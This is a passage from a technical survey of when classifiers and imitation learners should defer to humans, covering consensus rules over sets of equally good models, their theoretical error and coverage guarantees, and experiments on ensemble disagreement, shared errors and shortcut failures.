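The method was more successful at detecting unfamiliar images. To score an image, Rubinstein and colleagues take the highest probability that any of the five models gives each class and add these up. The score is 1 if all five models are certain of the same class and 5 if they are certain of five different ones. A random unfamiliar image scored higher than a random ordinary one with a frequency of 0.977 for wildlife photographs containing none of the training classes and 0.681 for lightly corrupted versions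 of ordinary images, where chance would give 0.5. The best standard ensemble, using its averaged confidence as the score, reached 0.969 and 0.642.

The settings that worked best for unfamiliar classes reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 85.4 to 82.9 per cent. Those that worked best for corrupted images reduced it to 1.0 per cent, because the five models gave five different answers to almost every ordinary image, so a consensus rule would almost never produce an answer.

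The ensemble tuned for unfamiliar classes is more useful. Its five models gave an average of 1.36 different answers to an ordinary image and 4.68 to a wildlife photograph. These averages imply that a consensus rule would defer on between 9 and 36 per cent of ordinary images and at least 92 per cent of the wildlife photographs. It would also defer on at least 78 per cent of another collection of unfamiliar images. Five networks that differed only in their seeds gave an average of 1.23 different answers per image on that collection, so a consensus rule over them would defer on at most 23 per cent of it.

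## Can a system defer well without knowing which explanation is right?

A system can defer well without knowing which explanation is right, provided that the right one is among the candidates it consults. Under the consensus rule, it answers only when all its candidate models agree on an input, and defers otherwise. If one of the candidates is correct, every answer the system gives is correct, even on inputs from a new source, because it matches that candidate's answer. The hard part is finding a set of candidates that includes a correct one and still agrees often enough to be useful.

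### Why the consensus rule never errs

Suppose a class F of rules contains a rule f* that gives the correct label for every input, and suppose all the training labels are correct. Let V be the set of rules in F that fit every training example. V is the Rashomon set at tolerance ε = 0, and learning theorists call it the version space. The proof has three steps:

1. f* fits every training example, so f* is in V.
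2. The system answers an input x only if every rule in V gives x the same label.
3. f* is one of those rules, so the system's label is f*(x), which is correct.

The argument does not depend on where x comes from, so it holds for ordinary inputs, shifted inputs and inputs chosen by an adversary. The engineer does not need to know which member of V is f*, or how probable each member is. The argument also works for any other set that contains f*, such as a Rashomon set with a wider tolerance, although the members of a larger set agree on fewer inputs.

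The argument holds only if f* is in the set and the same f* labels both the training data and the new inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector for illegal images. If the law changes after training, the correct label for an image may change too. Every rule in V could then agree on a label that is out of date.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this method the consistent selective strategy. They prove that no other method that is certain never to err can answer more inputs. In the two-cue example, suppose another system labels a round blue object 1. The colour rule and the "both" rule fit the training data but label that object 0. If either were the true rule, the training data would be the same and the system would be wrong. A system that must never err therefore has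 to defer on that object too. The usual practice of deferring when a model's confidence is low does not rule out errors, since a network that has learned the colour rule can be very confident about the round blue object.

### How often the rules agree on familiar inputs

A system that always defers never errs either, so the consensus rule is worth using only if its coverage is high. For a finite class F and n training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

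coverage ≥ 1 − [ (ln 2) × min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ) ] / n

|F| is the number of rules and |X| is the number of possible inputs. To see why this holds, take any group of rules that disagree on more than a share s of inputs. The whole group can remain in V only if its rules agree on all n training inputs, which has probability at most (1 − s)ⁿ. We need to check at most 2 to the power min(|F|, |X|) such groups, so with enough examples it is unlikely that any of them remains entirely in V.

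With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 13,900 examples to guarantee 95 per cent coverage. The standard bound for learning a single rule with at most 5 per cent error requires only about 200, because that number grows only with the logarithm of |F|.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the dependence on |F| is unavoidable in general. In a class where each rule assigns 1 to a different single input and 0 to all others, each training example labeled 0 rules out at most one rule. The surviving rules disagree on every input that one of them labels 1, so the system has to defer on all those inputs.

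When the class of rules is infinite, coverage may be zero. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the rules are all the straight lines. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the training points on each arc, and for almost every new point in a gap, some line fits the whole sample but puts that point on the wrong side. The system therefore defers on essentially everything, however much data it has. This is a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that coverage approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

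*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites a result that uses a quantity called the star number to determine which classes of rules guarantee few deferrals. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some rule has, for each input, another rule in the class that differs from it on that input but agrees on the rest of the set. If the star number s is finite, a system that sees T inputs from one source defers on at most about s × log T of them. If s is infinite, no such guarantee holds for every source. The flexible class described earlier, in which a separate model differs from the rest on each point, has the largest possible star number.

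A system can apply the rule without listing V. For linear rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new input to the training data with one label and check whether a linear boundary can still separate the two classes, then repeat the check with the other label. If a boundary exists in both cases, V contains rules that disagree about the input, and the system defers. Marx and colleagues used a similar search to measure ambiguity.

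### Coverage on a new source

The guarantee against errors holds on shifted inputs, but the coverage bound does not. In the two-cue example, a system trained on a million objects answers on every object from the training distribution and defers on every object from a source of mismatched objects.

Goldwasser and colleagues handle new sources by allowing a few errors and using unlabelled inputs from the new source. Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier h, then searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible. It defers wherever the two differ and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. The search stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share e of the new inputs. Each round removes more than that share, so there are fewer than 1/e rounds.

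The search works without knowledge of f* because f* is itself a possible rival. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction e of the new inputs, f* would disagree with h on all of those and agree with it on the training data, so the search could not have stopped. In the two-cue example, if h is the colour rule, the strongest rival is the shape rule, so one round is enough to defer on every mismatched object.

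With n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled new ones, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the system errs on at most 2e of the new inputs and defers on at most e of the training-like ones, where

e = √( 8v ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For straight lines in a plane, v is 3. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, e is about 16 per cent, which allows errors on 32 per cent of the new inputs. With a million of each, e is 1.9 per cent. The guarantee is weak for small samples, but it covers the straight-line class on which a system that must never err may have no coverage. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no method can do much better.

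Goldwasser and colleagues set no fixed limit on how often the system defers on the new source, because no method could keep to one. The share of new inputs deferred is at most the share of training-like inputs deferred plus the total variation distance between the two sources. That distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, as when the new source contains only mismatched objects. The system can also defer more often for some people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial systems that judged gender from photographs and were much less accurate for people with darker skin, probably because developers had trained them mostly on lighter-skinned faces. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

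### Learning from the answers

When a system defers to a human, it usually gets an answer, which it can use to shrink the set. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that receives inputs one at a time, possibly from an adversary. For each input, it must either give an accurate answer or admit that it doesn't know and receive the correct label. It must never answer wrongly, except with a small probability δ, and it may admit ignorance only a limited number of times.

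If H is finite and contains the true rule, and the labels have no noise, the consensus rule meets both demands. Whenever the remaining rules disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong about it, and the label eliminates that rule. The learner therefore asks for at most |H| − 1 labels before a single rule remains.

After training in the two-cue example, four rules remain, so the bound is three questions. Two are enough because each answer halves the set. If the system asks about a round object that is not red and receives the label 1, the shape rule and the "either" rule remain. If it then asks about a red object that is not round and receives the label 0, only the shape rule remains.

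Li and colleagues use the example of a bar to show the value of a restricted class. One of the bar's regulars starts a fight whenever present, unless a particular other regular is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars there are 1,024 guest lists, and an owner who memorised outcomes might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the consensus rule needs at most 89 questions.

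Refusing to risk any errors can require a very large number of questions. Suppose that the label is 1 exactly when every variable in some unknown subset of n yes/no variables is 1. A learner that may guess can answer 0 when unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a learner that may not guess can need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 variables, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can need about a million questions.

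Active learning uses disagreement in the same way, but the system chooses which inputs to have labelled instead of waiting for them to arrive. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) explains that a selective classifier can do this by requesting labels for exactly the inputs on which it would abstain.

Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, apply the idea to small decision trees. Their method, UNREAL, uses TreeFARMS to list every near-optimal tree, then groups the trees that make identical predictions and keeps one from each group. Each remaining tree votes on every unlabelled example. The method requests a label for the example with the highest vote entropy,

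− Σ (share of votes for label y) × ln(share of votes for label y)

and then rebuilds the whole set with the new label included.

Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing which examples to label by the votes of a Rashomon set gave better predictions on most of their five datasets than using a random forest, whose trees include some poor ones. The improvement reached 20 per cent on one artificial dataset. Keeping duplicate trees sometimes worked slightly better than removing them. As labels accumulated, the number of distinct sets of predictions fell towards a few, although the number of trees usually kept growing. The theory predicts this shrinking for zero tolerance and noiseless data, but here the tolerance was above zero and some of the data were noisy. Nguyen and colleagues claim faster theoretical convergence in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they leave a proof to future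 work.

Vote entropy is useful for choosing which example to label next, but it is a poor guide to when it is safe to answer. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. An active learner would choose the even split because either label eliminates half the candidates. A system that answered whenever entropy was low would ignore a single disagreeing candidate, as would a system that relied on high self-consistency.

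### Asking a demonstrator

The consensus rule also applies to a system that takes a series of actions, where one mistake can change everything that follows. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator that tries to act as a demonstrator would, in a world that never resets. The demonstrator may act partly at random, so a single observed action rarely eliminates a model of the demonstrator. The imitator therefore gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

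At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model in its leading set if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and α is 0.05, the leading set contains the first three. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. If one leading model gives actions A and B probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and another gives them 60 and 40, the imitator does A with probability 60 per cent, does B with probability 10 per cent, and asks with probability 30 per cent. When every leading model is certain, this is the same as the consensus rule, in which the imitator acts if the models agree and asks if they do not.

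The main assumption is that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models, with some initial weight w above zero. The class of models can be infinite as long as someone could number its members, as with all computer programs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove a limit on asking. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

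expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite even over infinitely many steps, so θ must shrink towards zero, but the imitator may still go on asking forever. For example, if θ fell like 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first 100 million. As long as the true policy stays in the leading set, the imitator's own choices also converge to the demonstrator's.

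A further theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts, provided that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator falls to zero as its probability under the demonstrator does, but very slowly.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each client wants each of four features, such as a Michelin star, with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations clearly do not match these probabilities. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator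 asked a question on roughly 4 per cent of requests.

The theoretical guarantees are far weaker than this result. With the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights for all the models, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the limit on disasters contains the same constant. The theorems therefore prove that the system eventually asks less often, but they don't give a useful estimate of when. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that α is hard to set because it must be well below w, which nobody knows. They also accept that in many realistic settings no model in the class will match the demonstrator exactly.

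Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that imitates an expert and can stop but cannot ask for help. Their example is a self-driving car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and should pull over in a blizzard. The learner has full records of an expert driving in the training environment, and records from the new environment that show where the expert went but not which controls they used. It follows one policy that fits the training records, and compares it with a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit them. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

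Goel and colleagues prove that the set of validators can be small. Suppose someone draws 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger departs from the base policy before all 19 validators, so that they miss its departure, is at most 1 in 20. Using game theory, Goel and colleagues extend this to every policy that fits the training records, including the expert's own, which the learner cannot identify. A set of 1/ρ validators is enough to limit missed departures to at most a share ρ of the recorded journeys, however long the journeys are and however many policies fit.

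Training 19 networks with different seeds doesn't provide this guarantee because it meets neither argument's requirements. The symmetry argument requires the true policy to be as likely to turn up as any other draw, and the game-theoretic version requires a search through all the policies that fit.

### What the consensus rule costs

Suppose there are d candidate rules, each using a different yes/no cue, and all the cues match in training. After a shift, the cues become independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rules then all agree only when every cue is 1 or every cue is 0. Each case has probability 1/2^d, so the coverage is 2^(1 − d).

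The table compares this class with the class of all possible rules, assuming that the system receives the correct label each time it defers. "On average" means averaged over objects that arrive at random from the shifted source.

| Cues | Coverage at first | Most questions, single-cue rules | Questions on average, single-cue rules | Most questions, all rules allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
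| 3 | 25% | 2 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 5 | 6% | 4 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9 | 3.6 | 1,022 |

With ten cues, a system that cannot learn from human answers is almost useless, because it refers 998 of every 1,000 inputs to a human. If it does learn from them, it needs to refer only a few inputs early on, because each answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong cues.

A class that allows every possible rule has the same coverage at first, because the training data determine the labels of only the same two kinds of object. But an answer about one kind of object gives the system no information about any other. For any input the system has not seen, the class contains a rule that differs from the true rule only on that input and so fits all the data. The system therefore defers on every new kind of object, and if the inputs are photographs, no two of which are identical, it never stops deferring.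 Large neural networks come close to allowing every possible rule.

How useful the consensus rule is thus depends on the class, which the engineer has to choose using something other than the training data. A large class is more likely than a small one to contain the true rule, but its members rarely agree, while a small class quickly narrows to a single rule that may be wrong.

Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, restricts the class by assuming smoothness. A fixed network first turns each image into a point in a space where similar images should be close together. The class contains every classifier that fits the labelled points and whose margin, one label's score minus the highest score among the others, changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose a labelled image of a frog has a margin of at least 2, and L is 4. At a distance of 0.3 from that image, every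 classifier in the class still has a margin of at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8 for "frog", so they all agree and the system answers. At a distance of 0.6, the margin could be as low as −0.4, so the system defers unless another labelled image guarantees agreement.

Khosravani tested this on two sets of small images. With labels for 0.5 per cent of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, the rule could answer between 14 and 80 per cent of them, depending on how the system chose which images to label. The network that placed the images had already trained on the dataset's separate training images, so the system did not rely on these labels alone. More labels did not always help. With the selection method that did best at 0.5 per cent, the share of house-number images in SVHN that the rule could answer fell from 78 to 61 per cent when 5 per cent were labelled, because retraining also changed the smoothness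 limit.

Khosravani notes that the method certifies agreement, which implies correctness only under further assumptions, such as well-separated classes. These assumptions matter when there is a shortcut. If the network that embeds the images encodes colour but not shape, it places a round blue object among the blue training objects, and every smooth classifier gives the object the same wrong label.

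Another way to limit needless deferrals is to accept some errors and assign a loss to deferring. Much of the theory that Mao (2025) reviews in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* takes this approach. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, so the system should answer when the probability of error is below c. If an engineer thought all 100 candidates equally likely to be right and 99 of them agreed, the chance of error would be 1 per cent, and the system should answer if c is above 0.01. But the engineer now has to say how probable each explanation is, which the consensus rule did not require. If the engineer estimates this by counting trained networks, 99 networks that learned the colour rule will outweigh one that learned the shape rule.

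### Noisy labels

When labels are noisy, keeping only the rules that fit every training example may well exclude the true one. If each label independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the true rule fits all of 1,000 examples is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the remedy of dropping a rule only when its error is clearly higher than the lowest error in the class.

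For a finite class F, an engineer can calculate a safe tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every rule on n examples is within √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n) ) of its true error. Setting ε to twice this bound keeps the best rule in the Rashomon set. For the 16 rules in the two-cue example, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.11. Even if a quarter of the labels are wrong, the true error of the next-best rules is 0.25 higher than that of the four good ones, so they fall outside the set. The consensus rule then behaves as it did without noise.

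The guarantee is weaker when the data are noisy. Every answer the system gives matches that of the best rule in the class, but that rule may itself be wrong about a noisy outcome. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that, under certain conditions on the noise, the share of inputs on which such a system defers shrinks towards zero as the training sample grows. In the best case it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m examples, so halving that share takes four times as much data. They add that the method is hard to run exactly, because finding the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data is computationally hard.

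Noise in the human's answers is more dangerous, because a system that eliminates a rule after one contrary answer can discard the true rule over a single mistake. Li and colleagues' method handles noise by asking repeatedly. It asks 738 times to estimate the probability of a yes/no outcome to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. To choose between two rules, it adds up each rule's squared errors on the inputs where they disagree. Once there have been enough of these inputs to make a wrong choice unlikely, it drops the rule with the larger total.

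Under a shift, "the best rule in the class" is also ambiguous, because the best rule on the training distribution may do badly elsewhere. In the faulty-instrument version of the two-cue example, the colour rule is perfect in training, but a system that matched it everywhere would be wrong about half the time on a source where the cues were independent. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that a single rule errs on at most a share η of the cases from each source, and they prove that no method can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and deferrals much below √η. If the instrument keeps making mistakes on one object in ten, the shape rule meets the assumption with η = 0.1, and √η is about 32 per cent.

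An engineer can trade errors against deferrals within this limit. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn algorithms that can only accept or reject a new dataset as a whole into ones that defer input by input. If λ measures how badly the best single rule fits both sources, the resulting system defers on about a share r of training-like inputs and errs on about a share λ/r of new ones, up to constant factors. The engineer can choose r. With λ = 0.01, deferring on 10 per cent of training-like inputs keeps errors on the new source on the order of 10 per cent, and deferring on 20 per cent keeps them on the order of 5 per cent.

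### When the true rule is missing

If the set does not contain the true rule, the proof fails at its first step. Li and colleagues list this case as an open problem. Their learner can sometimes detect it, because if the answers eliminate every rule in the class, the true rule was never there. But this may happen too late or not at all. Suppose an engineer allows only the shape rule and the colour rule, and the true rule is "both". The system asks about a round object that is not red, receives the label 0, and eliminates the shape rule. It then wrongly assigns the label 1 to every red object that is not round, and asks no further questions.

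A sampled set of neural networks has the same weakness, because it can easily lack a network that disagrees when the others are wrong. The set can be safe without containing the true rule, as long as its members never all give the same wrong answer. For example, when the true rule is shape, a system that holds only the "both" and "either" rules is safe because it defers on every mismatched object.

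This protection can vanish once the system starts to learn. If it asks about a round object that is not red and eliminates the "both" rule, it is left with the "either" rule and will mislabel every red object that is not round. The system becomes less safe even though the answer it received was correct. A system with a sampled set should therefore be slower to discard candidates than the theory for complete sets allows. It could keep checking the eliminated networks for disagreement on kinds of input that no human has yet labelled, though it would then defer more often. Or it could keep sending a few unanimous cases to a human to check for errors that all the candidates share.

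## Does deferring on disagreement work in experiments?

The guarantee behind the consensus rule holds only if one of the candidate models has learned the right rule. An engineer with a few dozen trained networks cannot check this, so only experiments can show whether deferring on disagreement helps in practice. It does help on ordinary test data, because models disagree mostly on inputs that they often get wrong. It does not catch errors that all the models share, and there is little direct evidence on whether it helps with inputs where a shortcut fails.

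### How much disagreement triggers a deferral?

Experiments differ widely in how many dissenting models they let a system ignore. The strictest rule, consensus, allows none. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four image networks on each of five medical datasets, including chest X-rays and breast ultrasound scans. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the final layer. A system of two, five or ten copies gave a diagnosis only when all of them agreed.

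Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, let the models vote and applied a statistical test to the two labels with the most votes. If those labels have a and b votes, with a larger than b, the test computes

p = 2 × (chance of at most b heads in a + b flips of a fair coin)

The system answers when p is at most 5 per cent. A system of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 per cent. With ten models, a 9 to 1 vote passes (2.1 per cent) and an 8 to 2 vote fails (10.9 per cent). With 20 models, a 15 to 5 vote passes. Adding models therefore raises this system's coverage, whereas it lowers the coverage of a system that requires unanimity.

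Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on random resamples of the training data and had the system abstain on any input whose self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree, was below 0.75. By their formula, the system still predicts when up to 14 of the 101 models differ from the majority.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, used probabilities instead of votes. They fine-tuned one pretrained language model many times with different seeds and kept 100 near-optimal copies for each task. An ensemble of these copies sends an input x to a human when the following score is below a threshold:

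score(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |f_k(x) − f_k(v)|

Here f̄(x) is the average probability that the models give to label 1, f_k is one of the models, and v is a slightly altered version of the model's internal representation of the input. Suppose the alterations change the probabilities by 0.02 on average. If five models all give 0.9, the score is 0.38. If three give 0.9 and two give 0.1, the average is 0.58 and the score is 0.06. Five models that all give 0.58 also score 0.06, so this trigger does not distinguish disagreement between confident models from uncertainty that all the models share.

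The number of dissenters a system ignores matters most when few models have learned the right rule. Suppose 15 of 20 networks have learned the colour rule and five have learned the correct shape rule. Given a round blue object, a system that requires unanimity defers, but one that uses the voting test gives the colour rule's wrong answer. This is consistent with the theorem of Black and colleagues, which states that, on any input, the voting system has at most a 5 per cent chance of giving an answer other than the one training produces most often, which in this example is wrong.

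### Gains on familiar inputs

The table gives results from these four studies. In all of them, the test inputs came from the same source as the training data.

| Study and task | Candidate models | System defers when | Share answered | Accuracy on answered inputs | Accuracy without deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, German credit | 20 networks | the vote is closer than 15 to 5 | 84% | 80% | 75% |
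| Black and colleagues, warfarin dosing | 20 networks | the vote is closer than 15 to 5 | 97% | 69% | 69% |
| Cooper and colleagues, census income | 101 random forests | more than 14 dissent | roughly 75% | 92% | 83% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2 networks | they disagree | 97% | about 84% | 83% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, detecting paraphrases | 100 language models | the score is below a threshold | at least 68% | about 96% | 83% |

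Some of these entries are calculated from published figures. Black and colleagues count an abstention as an error, so accuracy on the inputs answered is their reported accuracy divided by the share answered. For German credit this is 0.664 / 0.835, or about 80 per cent. Cooper and colleagues report an error of 8 per cent on the people their system answered for, close to 40 per cent on those it abstained on, and 17 per cent for the average single forest. These figures are consistent with the system abstaining on roughly a quarter of people.

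The deferred inputs were much harder than the rest. With ten networks, the figures from Black and colleagues imply that an ordinary majority vote would have been wrong on about 40 to 60 per cent of the deferred inputs, depending on the dataset. The error on all inputs ranged from 2.5 to 31 per cent. So about half of the deferrals prevented an error and the rest were unnecessary, which is a good tradeoff if an error is several times as bad as a deferral.

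Some of the gain comes from combining forests rather than from deferring. The 83 per cent in the census row is the average accuracy of a single forest, and combining 101 forests improves accuracy even without abstentions. Cooper and colleagues also tried making each of the 101 voters a combination of many models. The voters then agreed more often, so the system abstained less, but its error on the people it answered for rose from 8 to 14 per cent.

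Banerjee and colleagues come closest to measuring what extra models add, since their score also works for a single model. In the paraphrase task, about 40 per cent of errors went unreviewed with a single model, about 25 per cent with ensembles of three and about 15 per cent with the full pool of 100. Adding models beyond about ten made little difference. However, larger ensembles also led to more correct predictions being reviewed at the same threshold, so part of the gain may come from sending more predictions to review. Banerjee and colleagues chose the threshold by capping the share of inputs sent for review at the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, which they calculated from labelled held-out data that an engineer facing a new source would not have.

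Requiring many models to agree can mean deferring on a large share of cases. With one network type, all 50 copies agreed on all but 1.2 per cent of the blood-cell images. With another, they all agreed on only half the ultrasound scans, so a system that required unanimity would refer half the patients, even though the copies were right on 88.5 per cent of scans on average. The ultrasound dataset has only 546 training images and 156 test images, which makes it hard to tell good models from worse ones. Lockfisch and colleagues found that, with one network type, copies with test errors of about 10 and 21 per cent were statistically indistinguishable, so both counted as near-optimal.

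### Errors that every model shares

The warfarin row shows the main weakness of these systems. An ordinary ensemble of 20 networks recommended the wrong dose of this blood thinner for 31 per cent of patients. Deferring on the 3 per cent of patients with close votes barely changed the error rate, because the networks mostly made the same mistakes.

Chest X-rays are a clearer case. Lockfisch and colleagues trained networks that were wrong on about 17 per cent of the X-ray labels, but two copies disagreed on only about 3 per cent. By the same arithmetic as for the COMPAS classifiers, the two copies were both wrong on about (17 + 17 − 3) / 2 = 15.5 per cent. A system that deferred whenever they disagreed would catch about one error in eleven. The researchers warn that agreement within an ensemble is not evidence of correctness, and attribute the X-ray errors to biases that all the copies share.

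The labels may be one source of this shared bias. Some training labels marked a condition as uncertain, and the researchers converted these to "present" for three of the five conditions tested and to "absent" for the other two. If the conversion was often wrong, every copy would have learned the same mistakes.

Better models reduced disagreement on some datasets. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on both the ultrasound scans and the retinal scans. The share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 points on the ultrasound scans and 9.9 points on the retinal scans. On the X-rays, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much.

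Models can also agree on a label for different reasons. Black and colleagues prove that two networks can give every input the same label while the features that most affect their outputs differ on almost every input. On the German credit data, two networks with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. A system that counts votes would detect these differences only on inputs where they lead to different labels.

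### Asking about the reasons

One group built its trigger around these reasons. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* studies image networks that first predict concepts a person can name, such as "has stripes", and then predict the label from those concepts. The researchers trained ten such networks together, penalizing similar concept predictions between networks, and checked that each was within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model in both label accuracy and concept accuracy.

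The penalty made the networks rely on different concepts. For two similar bird species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, the networks' concept predictions had a similarity of 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.80 for networks that differed only in their seeds. The researchers also reversed five concept predictions at a time for photographs of tigers, and the same change could leave one network's accuracy unaffected and reduce another's by up to 99.5 percentage points.

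The system adds up the weights of the networks that support each label. If no label has a large enough share, it asks an expert whether a particular concept is present in the image, and then changes the weight of each network m:

weight of m ∝ exp(−loss of m on the concepts the expert has confirmed)

Suppose six networks predict "beaver", four predict something else, and the system needs an 80 per cent share to answer. The expert confirms that the animal has paws, to which the six networks had each given a probability of 0.9 and the other four 0.3. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each network's weight becomes proportional to the probability it gave. The share for "beaver" rises from 60 per cent to 5.4 / 6.6, or 82 per cent, so the system answers "beaver". If the share stays too low, the system queries the expert about more concepts, and abstains if the share is still too low when no concepts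 are left.

The researchers tested this on one animal class and one type of skin lesion, using ordinary test images. Their ten networks answered more inputs, with fewer questions and higher accuracy on the inputs they answered, than either ten networks that differed only in their seeds or a system that measured a single network's uncertainty. The skin images had no human concept labels, so the researchers generated the concepts automatically, and the "expert" answers in that test presumably came from the same process.

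This method corrects networks that misperceive an image, but it does not help choose between two cues. Suppose the system asks an expert whether a blue object is round. A network that uses shape and one that uses colour can both detect the roundness correctly and still disagree about whether it determines the label. The expert's answer then leaves the two networks weighted equally, and the system abstains. To find out which cue is right, the system would have to ask for the label.

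### Inputs that break the shortcut

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested deferral on inputs where a shortcut fails, but it deferred when one model had low confidence, not when several models disagreed. It used five datasets with known shortcuts. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in a chest X-ray, and the shortcut is the chest tube that doctors often use to treat it. A model that relies on the tube does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed.

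On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the system deferred on more inputs. In the group with the lowest accuracy to begin with, the results were much worse:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to identify hair colour and the shortcut is gender, accuracy in this group fell as the system deferred more.
- On the X-rays, the bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some levels of deferral and fell at others.
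- On pairs of sentences, where the shortcut is a negation word, deferring on half of all inputs raised it from 65 to 75 per cent. In the next-worst group, accuracy rose from 77 to 95 per cent.

Deferring can lower accuracy on the remaining cases when a model is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 patients without tubes, and the system defers on the 30 about whom the model is least confident. If the model was right about 25 of those 30, its accuracy on the other 70 is 35 / 70, or 50 per cent. Jones and colleagues found unusually many confident errors in the worst groups. On the worst group, the real systems did substantially worse than hypothetical ones that gave the same numbers of correct and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random.

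Jones and colleagues got similar results with a trigger based on dropout, which compares random variants of one network. When they instead trained a model to be about equally accurate in every group before any deferral, deferring helped all the groups. But this training requires examples that break the shortcut, with labels to identify them, and an engineer who has those already knows about the shortcut.

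Disagreement between networks could in principle catch errors that confidence misses. For example, a network that uses colour might give a round blue object a 1 per cent probability of label 1, while a network that uses shape gives it 99 per cent. Each network is very confident, but a system that compares them will defer.

None of the five studies that used disagreement tested it on inputs chosen to break a shortcut. Jones and colleagues had such inputs but did not compare separately trained models. The best indirect evidence comes from experiments with other aims. If two of the ResNet-50 runs that D'Amour and colleagues trained answered only when they agreed, they would be wrong on nearly half of the ObjectNet images they answered. The diversified ensembles of Rubinstein and colleagues would defer on nearly all photographs of unfamiliar animals, but an unfamiliar animal is a much more obvious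 change than a familiar object with one misleading cue. Cohen and colleagues' simulated travel agent asked for help successfully, but its clients' preferences never changed.

A direct test would not be hard to run, because the bird photographs without mismatched backgrounds already exist, and so do methods for training two networks to use different cues. An experimenter would apply the consensus rule to such a pair of networks and report coverage and error separately for each combination of bird and background.

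### Correcting the models instead of deferring

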